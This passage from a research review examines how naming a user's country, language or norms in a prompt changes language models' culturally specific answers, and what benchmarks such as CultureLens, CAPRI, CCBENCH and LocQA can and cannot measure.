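The gap between accuracy with and without the label depends as much on the type of question as on the model. For Gemma 2 9B, adding the label raised accuracy from 47% to 100% on the city questions and from 55% to 91% on the names, but only from 74% to 88% on the questions adapted from CulturalBench. "I live in Turkey" nearly gives away the answer to the question about Chicago and Istanbul, so a benchmark with many such questions will produce large gaps regardless of what the models know about Turkish customs.

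### Naming the culture and naming the norm

Arif and colleagues kept the language fixed and separately varied whether the prompt gave the country, the norm or a value behind it. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, which a language model wrote from the country profiles in the Cultural Atlas. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model being tested has to say what the host should do with it. The prompt can add the country (Indonesia), the norm (people do not open gifts straight away) or, in about a third of the scenarios, a relevant value such as avoiding offence. The eight conditions are none of this information, each of the three alone, the country with the value, the country with the norm, all three, and the country with a false norm (people open gifts straight away).

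Each scenario also comes in two formats. In the choice format, the model picks one of two options. In the free-text format, it writes advice, and two model judges decide whether the advice agrees with the norm in the Cultural Atlas. The judges never see which condition the model was in. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the true norm.

| Added to the scenario | Llama 3.1 8B, choice | Llama 3.1 8B, free text | Gemma 3 12B, choice | Gemma 3 12B, free text | Qwen 3.5 27B, choice | Qwen 3.5 27B, free text |
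|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 85.6 | 76.0 | 97.8 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

Naming the country raised the free-text scores by 14.5 to 22.8 points but the choice scores by only 5.7 to 11.4. The scenarios and models were the same, so the size of the gain depends partly on the answer format. Choice scores are high even when the country is not named, perhaps because many of the norms hold in a lot of countries or because the right option sounds more polite.

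These gaps do not shrink in larger models. In free text, the smallest model gained the least from the country's name. The models come from different companies, so size may not be the reason, but the pattern makes sense. Naming the country can only bring out knowledge that a model already has. A model that learns more about Indonesia will improve mainly on the questions that mention Indonesia, which widens its gap. Something similar may have happened between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Nunchi-Bench, where both scores rose and the gap did not close.

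Naming the norm helped more than naming the country, since the norm more or less states the answer. Yet naming the country still added 13 to 17 points to the free-text scores once the norm was in the prompt, even though the model had nothing left to recall. Arif and colleagues traced about nine tenths of this extra gain to norms that contradicted the answer the model gave with no evidence. Outside the main English-speaking countries, models followed such a norm in 61% to 67% of cases without the country's name and in 88% to 92% with it. The name apparently makes an unfamiliar custom believable. If a user described her family's custom without saying where the family is from, then about a third of the time the advice would not fully follow it.

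### The country that models assume

With no country in the prompt, the free-text advice in CultureLens matched the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) much better than those of the other 70. The gap was 22 to 26 points, and naming the country cut it to between 7 and 9. Arif and colleagues also examined the numbers that each model computes just before it begins its answer. Adding "the United States" to a prompt changed these numbers less than adding any other country. The more a country's name changed them, the more it tended to improve the answers. All three models therefore seem to start from something close to an American default.

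When no society is named, the models default to their own picture of American norms, which is partly wrong. Eriksson and colleagues also had their four models rate the everyday scenarios without naming a society, then compared each model's ratings with the ones it gave for each of the 90 named societies. The ratings for the United States were the closest match in three models and the second closest in the fourth. But when they compared the unlabelled ratings with survey answers from real people, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th.

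*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) finds the same tendency in questions about values. Most of the eight models tested were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture, and seven moved towards the intended country when the prompt named one. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests this default directly, with questions that give no location and have different answers in different places.

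### Following a norm that is false

In the last row of the CultureLens table, the prompt names the country but misstates its custom. In the choice format, all three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they chose the option that the false norm supported more often than the correct one. In free text, Llama and Gemma gave the right advice less than a fifth of the time.

Arif and colleagues checked whether the models gave wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. They took scenarios that a model answered correctly from the country alone and added the false norm. Llama then still gave the right answer in 25.5% of cases and Gemma in 17.6%. When the researchers blocked the models from using the words of the false norm while writing, these figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%, which shows that the models still had the knowledge but the false statement had overridden it.

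The models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. All three models gave the right advice in less than 8% of cases when the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, and in 43% to 91% of cases when the user added a word of doubt.

This complicates using questions with a concept label to check what a model knows. With the country named, Llama and Gemma adopted a true norm that contradicted their earlier answer about 85% of the time, and a false one 74% to 77% of the time. Most of their success with true norms may therefore be compliance. If a prompt states that clocks are taboo presents in China and the model then advises against giving a clock, it may have learned about the taboo from the prompt. *CultureForest* uses a safer check that also presents each norm's negation.

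### Crossing the label with the language

The formula of Veselovsky and colleagues mixes the effects of language and label. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate them. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without the sentence "I am from [country]". Two model judges scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The averages over the three models were:

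| Language of the prompt | No country label | Country label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

The label and the local language each made the advice less individualist. With the label in place, using the local language instead of English made almost no difference on average, but the effect varied by model. Claude's advice became 0.14 points more collectivist, Gemini's became 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no clear difference.

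The value for English without a label needs care because Jeripity Venkata collected it only once, as an American baseline, and the judges saw each user's country when they scored. For Claude, the uncertainty interval for the label's effect includes zero. The Nigerian data allow a cleaner, paired comparison within one language. English served as the local language there, so the unlabelled Nigerian prompts were word for word the same as the American ones, and they scored 4.17, close to the American 4.23. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to 3.77. The label clearly changed the advice, though this comparison rests on ten dilemmas.

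Larger studies also find that naming the culture affects a model's answers more than using its language does. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, put 63 survey questions to ten models in eleven languages. Asking a model to answer from the perspective of a Turkish person, for example, brought its answers closer to those of real Turkish respondents than asking in Turkish did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in an English prompt. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that, for matching Chinese respondents, each method alone gave small gains and combining them gave mixed results.

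*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared what models answered when asked directly about a country's gender patterns with the patterns in the media the models generated. English prompts with a country label understated the difference that appeared in the local languages, so a test in English can miss part of it.

### What the label costs

Naming the country can change a model's answers, and may move them towards a stereotype. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with 24 open-ended writing prompts, such as requests for a story about a boy and his kite or an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. They had each model respond 30 times to each prompt in every language, with and without "I live in [country]", and measured how similar the texts were. The texts were more alike with that sentence than without it in all five models they compared.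 For Gemma 2 9B, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be noise.

GPT-4o compared pairs of texts and chose the more stereotyped one, with ties allowed. For Gemma 2 9B, it chose the labelled text in 12.5% of the Bengali comparisons and 40% of the English ones, and the unlabelled text in about 1% or less. It also rated the labelled texts as more faithful to the culture more often than the unlabelled ones. Both results occur because a story about a kite that never mentions Turkey can neither misrepresent Turkey nor represent it well. No readers from the countries concerned took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

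Some of the stereotypes are obvious. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer as a Dutch person, it gave running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories as its ideal job. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

On the survey questions that Jeripity Venkata used for comparison, Japan was the most individualist of his ten countries, with high acceptance of divorce and low religiosity. Yet the models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than those answers suggest. The label widened the gap, moving advice in Japanese from 3.90 to 3.63, against a survey value of 4.07. He concludes that the models follow an outdated image of Japan. The comparison is loose, however, because views on divorce and religion are an indirect guide to what a Japanese user would want to hear about a sick parent or a stubborn manager.

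*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found that country cues often changed models' answers a great deal, but not always toward real people's answers. The size of the change is therefore a poor measure of how much a cue helped.

### A study in which the country did not help

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five models to turn a short description into a formal map of the situation that a planning program could use, listing the people involved, what each can do and what may follow. In one of the 14 cultural scenarios, a robot is arranging the seats for a company dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member says the venue prefers to seat men and women apart. Each scenario came in two versions, with and without the country.

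An automatic check of whether the maps contained the important elements gave almost the same scores for both versions of the prompt. The largest change was a drop of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with a reference map fell in four of the five models when the prompt named the country, by 0.144 for Qwen and by much less for the others. DeepSeek's drop is not an independent result, because Djaffal and colleagues based its score without the country on the average effect in the other models. Each model made only one attempt at each version of a scenario, so even Qwen's drop may be partly due to chance.

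The result is still useful because the description of the dinner already contains the conflict between the host and the venue, and a good map leaves that conflict for the people in charge to settle. Naming Saudi Arabia adds little that the model needs, and it may lead a model to settle the conflict by assuming what people there want. Naming a country should help most when the answer depends on a fact about that country that the rest of the prompt leaves out.

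### From a gap to a diagnosis

A label gives a model information as well as a reminder, and a gap alone does not show which of them was missing. The gap is therefore only sometimes the share of questions on which the model had the knowledge and failed to use it.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) had two small models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents from 30 European countries, then compared the average answer for each country with the real one. When the models received only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real averages was -0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. Age and gender don't reveal whether someone is Norwegian or Portuguese, so the correlation of -0.03 doesn't measure what the models knew about those countries. Naming the country supplied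 the missing information, but it seems to have brought out only one broad assumption about each country, since adding education, politics and other personal details gave no consistent further gain.

To isolate the effect of the reminder, a researcher has to prompt the model to think about culture without naming one. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 an instruction of this kind, and it had a large effect. Veselovsky and colleagues did something similar inside Gemma 2 9B. They recorded the model's internal activations for prompts with and without a country label and calculated the average difference. Adding that difference to the activations while the model answered an unlabelled question recovered, on average, about half of the accuracy gain from the label. For each country, they also calculated a version from the other countries only, so it contained nothing about the country being tested.

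This general push raised accuracy on the unlabelled questions from 56% to 68% for Turkey, from 53% to 69% for Russia, from 63% to 69% for Bangladesh and from 55% to 59% for France. With the label, accuracy was between 88% and 92%, so the push recovered a little under a third of what the label added. Accuracy also improved on questions whose options came from several different cultures, which suggests that the push did more than steer the model away from the American option.

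So part of Gemma's gap arose because it did not use a hint it already had, the language of the question. The rest could come from missing information or a limit of the method. The labelled score is not an upper limit on a model's knowledge either. Even with the society named, the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and the researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

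A model that warns about the clock for "my Chinese colleague's father" but not for "my colleague's father" has the largest possible gap on that question, but it has made no mistake, because the second request contains no cue to where the family comes from. Even if there were a cue, the gap would not show whether the model missed it or worked out where the family came from and still did not apply what it knew. Miao and colleagues found the second kind of failure with units of measurement.

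## Replacing the name with cues in a conversation

If the user who wants a card to go with the wall clock mentions that the guests will bring red envelopes, the prompt has a cue in place of the culture label.

To warn the user for the right reason, the model has to:

1. infer the culture from the cue (the family is probably Chinese);
2. recall the convention (a clock is a bad present for an old man);
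3. use the convention in the answer (mention the clock, although the user asked only for a card).

A model that succeeds at each of the three steps 90% of the time, once it has managed the earlier ones, completes all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, so the more informative tests also check one of the steps separately. A model can also answer correctly without taking any of the steps, if its default answer happens to suit the user.

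### Units of measurement as a target

Miao and colleagues built a dataset called CAPRI to compare how well models infer a user's background with how well they act on it. They chose units of measurement because a country usually has one currency and one standard temperature scale, so the questions have a right answer, which is rare for questions about norms.

In each CAPRI conversation, a user talks to a chatbot about a picture. In one, the user contacts customer support about a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, gives a name and a phone number, and then asks for the temperature. Because the picture shows the reading, the question does not have to mention a unit. The model must reply with one number and one unit, and a text search checks whether the unit suits the user's country. Every conversation has six versions, shown here for a French user.

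| Version | Evidence about the user |
|---|---|
| Question only | None |
| Neutral conversation | None; neutral wording replaces the cues |
| One cue | The user gives the name Antoine, then asks the question |
| Two cues | The user also gives a phone number in the French format, then asks the question |
| Full conversation | Both cues, and the conversation runs to its natural end |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

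The explicit version has a culture label, so comparing it with the others measures the explicit–implicit gap. The dataset has 172 pictures with three conversations each, filled in for Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Miao and colleagues left the United Kingdom out of the questions about distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units. This leaves 4,992 conversations. In 3,672 of them, the question is about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price and has a correct unit. The rest are about times of day and vague quantities.

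The models did two tasks. In one, the prompt asked outright which country the user came from, which tests the first step alone. In the other, the model answered the user's question. Miao and colleagues connect the two with a formula for how an ideal model would answer:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X).

X is the conversation, B is a country the user might come from, and y is an answer. P(B | X) is the probability the model gives each country. P(y | X, B) is the probability of the answer if the user does come from that country. Suppose Antoine asks for the price of a chair, and the model gives France 90% and the United States 10%. If it always quotes euros to French users and dollars to Americans, it should answer in euros 90% of the time. The formula describes an ideal, and the researchers did not estimate its terms for any model, but it can help locate errors. When a model names the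 right country far more often than it uses the right unit, the problem is in P(y | X, B), which covers both recalling the convention and using it.

Without cues, the models almost never named the intended country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it almost perfect. Accuracy on units started higher, between 30% and 60%, because a model can guess a plausible unit from the picture, but it rose much more slowly. With both cues, it was still lower than accuracy on countries.

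Stating the country narrowed the difference in three of the four model families, which suggests that those models had learned the conventions and could apply them when told the country. The exception, Meta's Llama 3.2, seemed unable to connect a country with its units even then, so its problem may have been recall. CAPRI has no separate question such as "Which temperature scale do people use in France?", so the second and third steps are hard to tell apart. The only commercial model in the comparison was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for speed, so stronger models may do better.

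### Telling the model to take the steps

CAPRI's prompts leave out the culture label but include an instruction to take culture into account. In the appendix, the prompt for the unit task includes the instruction that the answer should be "customized to the user's preference and cultural background". Miao and colleagues still call the task implicit because the prompt has no instruction to work out the background first.

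The instruction makes the failures more striking, since the models used the wrong units even after a reminder that culture mattered. But because of the instruction, CAPRI does not show how often the models would adapt without a reminder. They would probably adapt less often, given how much a similar reminder helped GPT-4 with the shopping requests of Qiu and colleagues. The required format is also artificial, because an answer has room for only one temperature scale, while a helpful assistant that was unsure about a user could give both.

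Miao and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before they answered. Unit accuracy improved even without advice on what to think about, and it improved more when the prompt told the models to infer the user's background before choosing an answer. In the strongest models, this guidance nearly closed the gap. Unit accuracy sometimes exceeded accuracy at naming the country, which is possible because different countries can share units. For example, a model that mistakes a French user for a Belgian will still quote euros and degrees Celsius.

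The smaller models benefited less from the guidance. The researchers sorted the written reasoning by depth, from no mention of culture to an explicit link between the inferred country and the chosen unit. Under the guided prompt, the share with an explicit link was 3% for the smallest Gemma 4 model, 37% for the next and 93% for the largest. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers identified links by searching the text for connecting words such as "so" and "therefore". Nine of ten sampled cases from the second-deepest category made the link without such a word.

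*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in translation. A model could choose the correct translation of a culture-specific expression in a multiple-choice question but fail to use it when translating the sentence. Several models did better when one prompt asked them to list and explain such expressions and a second asked them to translate using their own notes.

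Both remedies depend on a plan that an ordinary user asking for the price of a chair would not think to provide.

A small experiment also shows that a model can identify the country without acting on that knowledge. Miao and colleagues translated the 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The language alone made the country easy to name, but without any other cue the model still quoted American dollars in 29% of its answers, compared with 5% when it had both cues.

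### Whether people can read the cues

A model's failure means little if people from the country cannot work out the right unit either. To check this, Miao and colleagues recruited annotators who had lived in the country concerned for at least five of the previous fifteen years. The annotators played the chatbot and read the full conversations with both cues. They had instructions, in red type, to fit the answer to the user's background. About a fifth of the conversations had American cues instead, to catch annotators who always gave the same unit.

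The annotators chose the right unit in 91.2% of 737 conversations from the main group and 75.0% of 124 American controls. For temperature, the figures were 95.3% and 65.8%, which suggests that some annotators answered in the scale they were used to. Accuracy in the main group ranged by country from 76.5% for Brazil to 98.6% for China, and the annotators for Israel got only one of their ten American controls right.

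The check supports the cues, but less strongly than the 91.2% figure suggests. The researchers reasonably discarded annotators who had pasted in nonsense, but they also discarded those who had got most of their answers wrong. Some of the second group may have read the conversations carefully and found the cues unhelpful.

Some cues also let a model infer which units to use without considering where the user lives. In a conversation about the distance between two cats, for example, the user remarks that it feels like 25 °C on the patio, and a model can go directly from Celsius to metres. A name such as Antoine gives no such direct hint about units, though names have other problems as cues.

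The choice of cue can affect a study's conclusions. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave seven models the same information about a user's gender, race or age in six ways, using names, direct statements and earlier conversations. The models' average answers were strongly correlated across the six, but the differences between groups of users changed with the type of cue, enough to alter some findings about bias. Direct statements produced larger differences than subtler cues. The study did not cover national cultures, but it suggests that results from phone numbers and shop names may not hold for other cues.

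A changed answer does not show that a model has adapted, either. For the questions about times of day, which have no right answer, Miao and colleagues found that answers differed between countries more often as cues accumulated. But the changes in Gemini's answers for ten pictures of clocks mostly went in the same direction for all countries. For example, the first cue changed an "evening" to a "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence of a cue, or to the different length of the conversation, than to the country the cue pointed to.

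### Users who keep only some customs

A model can infer from a user's country which currency to quote, but much less about how she wants to discuss an illness. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer which customs an individual keeps. It uses 60 personas, or invented users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.

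The researchers started from health profiles in Mosaica, a reference work on cultures and religions, and used a Gemini model to extract 95 norms and the values behind them. They then decided at random whether each persona held each value. The persona's attitude to a norm N follows from the average over the values behind it:

μ(N) = (1/|V_N|) × Σ A(v).

V_N is the set of values behind the norm, |V_N| is the number of values in the set, and the sum runs over them. A(v) is +1 if the persona holds value v and -1 if not. The persona follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, one Afghan norm is to hesitate before questioning a health adviser, and the values behind it are respect for authority and politeness. A persona who holds both values follows the norm, and one who holds neither avoids it. For a persona who holds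 just one, the average is zero and the norm does not count towards the score.

Unlike CAPRI, this setup penalises stereotyping. A model that recognised a persona as Afghan and applied every Afghan custom would be wrong about roughly half of the scored norms. The setup is somewhat less realistic as a result, because a person's values are more correlated with one another than a series of coin tosses would be.

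GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations between each persona and an AI assistant, three of them about health or daily life. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept greetings like "Namaste" and remarks about halal food. The model under test receives this history followed by one of 52 questions from online health forums, for a total of 3,120 combinations of persona and question.

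For every norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 also wrote a recommendation, and it then judged whether the answer satisfied it. For someone who fasts during Ramadan, for instance, a good answer might move the medicine to after sunset. The follow rate F is the share of recommendations met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate A is the share met for norms the persona avoids. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

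score = 2FA / (F + A),

which is low whenever either rate is low. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models tested, with these results:

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.036 |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
| The conversations and an instruction to reason about cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
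| A list of the norms that the persona follows and avoids | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

(The published score in the first row does not fit the formula, which gives about 0.065. The other three do.)

In the last row the model had nothing to infer or recall, and it still met fewer than a quarter of the recommendations for norms the persona follows. This result may overstate the model's failure to use information, because each answer had to satisfy many recommendations at once, about seven for an average Afghan persona and sixteen for a Chinese one. The norms include avoiding appointments on dates with a 4 in them and treating the left hand as unclean. Varadarajan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but advice about a rash probably could not sensibly accommodate sixteen preferences.

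The histories also leave less to infer than the design suggests. Norms about communication, such as saying "yes" only to show that one is listening, appear in a persona's manner of speaking. Norms about practices, such as following a diet or deferring to elders, appear as direct statements. Practices make up 59 of the 95 norms, and for them the history contains something close to a concept label. The models did better on practices for the Māori personas, but for the Afghan and Nepali personas they did better on communication, mainly on norms that the persona avoids.

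The grading adds more uncertainty. Two people graded 50 answers and agreed 74% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. Two graders who each passed a random 29% of answers, about the share of all recommendations that GPT-5.2 met when it had the history, would agree 59% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent bias in the judge would not, and the history changed GPT-5.2's rates by only three to four points.

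### A default that passes for skill

Without any conversation history, GPT-5.2 met 47.3% of the recommendations for norms the persona avoids. With the history, it met 51.7%, so it would have reached about nine tenths of that rate by ignoring the user. This is probably because many of these recommendations describe what chatbots do anyway. For example, a woman who does not want her family involved in medical decisions is happy with advice addressed to her alone, which is how chatbots normally write.

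Varadarajan and colleagues call the avoid rate a measure of resistance to stereotypes, but acknowledge that a Western default explains much of it. They also conclude that models do better for personas who avoid norms than for those who follow them. The rates support this, but the improvement over no history was only slightly larger for avoided norms (4.4 points) than for followed ones (3.0 points). When GPT-5.2 received the list of norms, it adapted far more to personas who follow them. The follow rate rose by 18.7 points over the first row, and the avoid rate rose by 3.6.

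The list made the avoid rate worse for two other models. The rate fell from 38.2% with no context to 27.7% with the list for DeepSeek-R1, and from 39.7% to 25.5% for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters. Perhaps naming a custom leads a model to mention it even to someone who rejects it.

CAPRI's totals have a similar weakness. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and American dollars would use the right unit about 74% of the time, because nearly all of the ten countries are metric. Without cues, the models scored lower than that, so they did not always follow this policy, but they tended towards it. Most of their answers used metric units, and Gemini gave every price in dollars. None of the ten countries uses both metric units and American dollars. When the models guessed a country without any cue, they chose the United States most often, although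 many answers were "unknown". So a model's defaults need not all come from one culture, and a model that assumes an American user may still answer in metres.

In CAPRI, prices test adaptation better than temperatures do, because a model that always answers in dollars is right for only one country in ten, while a model that always answers in Celsius is right for nine in ten.

The same doubt arises with multi-turn conversations. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini play users from 10 East and Southeast Asian regions who ask for help and reveal their circumstances a little at a time. The assistant sees only the conversation. A judge, also GPT-5 mini, checks the conversation against a hidden list of taboos and safety limits and marks it clean if the assistant broke none of them. Across 18 models, with 14,610 conversations each, an average of 81.2% were clean.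 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, at 91.0%.

Giving GPT-5 mini, as the assistant, the hidden information in advance raised its share of clean conversations by only 5.5 percentage points. The model may have already inferred most of what it needed from the user, but many of the conversations may also have given it little occasion to break a taboo. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father asks which terms to get in writing from a hotel before his child's wedding. The hidden list includes a taboo on holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month, but a model can list contract terms without breaking this taboo, even without any information about it. Running the same conversations with neutral details in place of the cultural ones would show how much of the 81.2% comes from avoiding taboos by accident.

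### Removing the need to recall

Another way to find the weak step is to use a test that does not require all three steps. CQ-Bench, which Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) present in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, tests only the inference step. A model wrote stories of 500 to 900 words in which four or five characters chat in places such as a restaurant or an office. Each story conveys five attitudes from international surveys, such as the view that work is a duty towards society. Lines that stated an attitude too openly were then rewritten. The researchers assigned the attitudes at random, so a reader has to work out what the characters think, and knowing a country's customs does not help.

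In one task, the model picks the attitudes that a story conveys from a list of 15. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.814 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.809, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.768 for three people who read 25 of the stories. In another task, the model identifies how the characters feel about a given statement. The people did better on this task, scoring 0.689 against 0.635 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.622 for o1. Many of the models' errors were about degree, such as choosing "neither agree nor disagree" for a character who agreed. Some people got about 80% right on this task and others closer to 50%, so some stories may have been too vague for anyone to interpret with confidence.

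By early 2025, the models were about as good as people at picking up attitudes, which fits the CAPRI finding that inferring is not the main obstacle. But the tasks differ a great deal, because in CQ-Bench the model is told that there is something to find, while a user who wants to buy a chair gives no such hint.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) removes the need for recall in a different way, by letting a model learn a norm it may not have known. The model talks to a partner from one of five cultures and tries to get something from them. The partner refuses unless the model follows an unstated norm. After each conversation, a judge gives the model a reputation score of -1, 0 or 1. The model can then write down a lesson, such as offering business cards with both hands, and consult it next time.

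The learners were small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and generally did better with such a memory than without one. Lessons written after a whole conversation worked better over time than notes updated at every turn. In the main experiment, the model always had its notes from an earlier run of the same scenario, so it could improve just by repeating what had worked. Liu and colleagues report that the lessons also helped in scenarios the model had not seen before, which is better evidence of learning.

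## When an unlabelled question has no single right answer

Some unlabelled questions contain cues to the culture, such as a phone number or a mention of red envelopes, but others contain none. If a user asks only for the emergency number, 911 is right for an American and wrong for someone in Japan, and nothing in the prompt indicates who is asking, so there is no single correct answer. A test writer can still put the Japanese number in the answer key, but the score will then measure whether the model assumes a Japanese user rather than what it knows about Japan.

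### The ceiling on a single answer

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 40% of the people who ask for the emergency number are American, 35% are British and 25% live elsewhere. The key accepts only 911 for the Americans, only 999 for the British and other numbers for the rest. A perfect reasoner knows all the numbers and all the percentages but cannot tell one user from another. If it has to give one answer, its best choice is 911, and it scores 40%. In general,

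ceiling = maxₐ Σ_c P(c) × 1{a is right in c},

where P(c) is the share of users from country c and a is any answer the model might give. Varying the answer makes things worse. A model that said 911 to a random 40% of users, 999 to 35% and a third number to the rest would be right at most 34.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²), even if everyone in the third group used the same number.

If the prompt named the country, the perfect reasoner would score 100%. Its explicit–implicit gap is therefore 60 points, even though it has all the relevant knowledge and missed no cue. A model that knows no emergency number except 911 also scores 40% on the unlabelled version, so scores on that version do not distinguish it from the perfect reasoner.

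The highest possible score also depends on which users the test writer has in mind. If the test assumes more British users than American ones, a model that always gives 999 as the emergency number would outscore one that always gives 911. A ranking based on such scores mostly shows which models' default answers fit the test writer's assumed mix of users.

### A test of the default

*Location Not Found* avoids the objection by using such questions to find out what models assume. Its benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions about facts that vary by place, such as the legal drinking age, the start of the fiscal year and the shape of a stop sign. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This gave 49 language-country pairs, called locales, and 2,156 answers (44 × 49).

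The translators had to keep the questions vague. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. The language is still a cue. The answer key covers only one country each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese, but 20 for Spanish.

The researchers gave 32 models the bare questions and let them answer freely. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then recorded which answers from the key each reply included. In a sample of 80, its judgments matched those of human checkers 92% of the time.

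The first measure is the US bias:

B_US = P_obs(US answer) − P_exp(US answer).

P_obs is the share of questions on which the model's reply includes the American answer. P_exp is how often that answer is also the local one, and subtracting it corrects for this overlap. For example, the key gives 21 as the drinking age in Indonesia, so a reply of "21" in Indonesian isn't evidence that the model defaults to American answers. If a language has four locales and one of them shares the American answer to a question, P_exp for that question is 25%. The researchers average the bias over the 11 languages other than English.

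The second measure, the regional bias, compares countries that share a language:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c).

Here P_obs(c) is country c's share of the matches between the model's answers and the local answers in that language, and P_exp(c) is its share in the key. A value above 1 means the country is overrepresented in the model's answers, and a value below 1 means it is underrepresented.

On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of the replies, compared with an expected 26%. The US bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The researchers sorted the American content by the part it played in the reply:

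| Type | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model says that it depends and lists the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model says 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
| Erasure | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |
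| Framing | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model explains Spanish and adds English for comparison |

In most of the remaining cases, the American answer was also a local one.

Erasure is plainly a fault, but intrusion is harder to condemn, since the Korean reply is reasonable when the user's location is unknown. P_exp corresponds to giving one local answer, so a longer list tends to raise the measured bias. A model that listed every local answer and always added the American one would have a bias of about 0.74, even though every user would find the right answer in its replies. Selection can also be reasonable, because 911 may be the single answer that suits the most Spanish speakers. The high share of extra examples that are American is better evidence of a skewed default.

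This also complicates the result on instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. In every model family compared, the tuned version had a higher US bias than the untuned one, though tuning generally reduced the regional bias. The tuned models also gave more answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. The researchers conclude that tuned models list more places to be inclusive, but tend to add the United States.

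The judge found no answer from the key in 18.2% of replies. These replies were refusals, were off topic, or said that it depends without naming a value. They all lower the measured US bias, so a model can look less American by not answering the question. Excluding them changed the ranking of the models only moderately (the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.81).

In the regional results, the models mostly favoured large or Western countries. Among Spanish-speaking countries, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Location Not Found* treats this as unfair to smaller countries, and its measure gives every country equal weight. But to be right for as many users as possible, a model should prefer the answers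 of populous countries, for the same reason that the perfect reasoner says 911. The models did this only mildly, since a tenfold increase in the number of speakers raised a country's score by just 0.19.

### What a model can do and what it assumes

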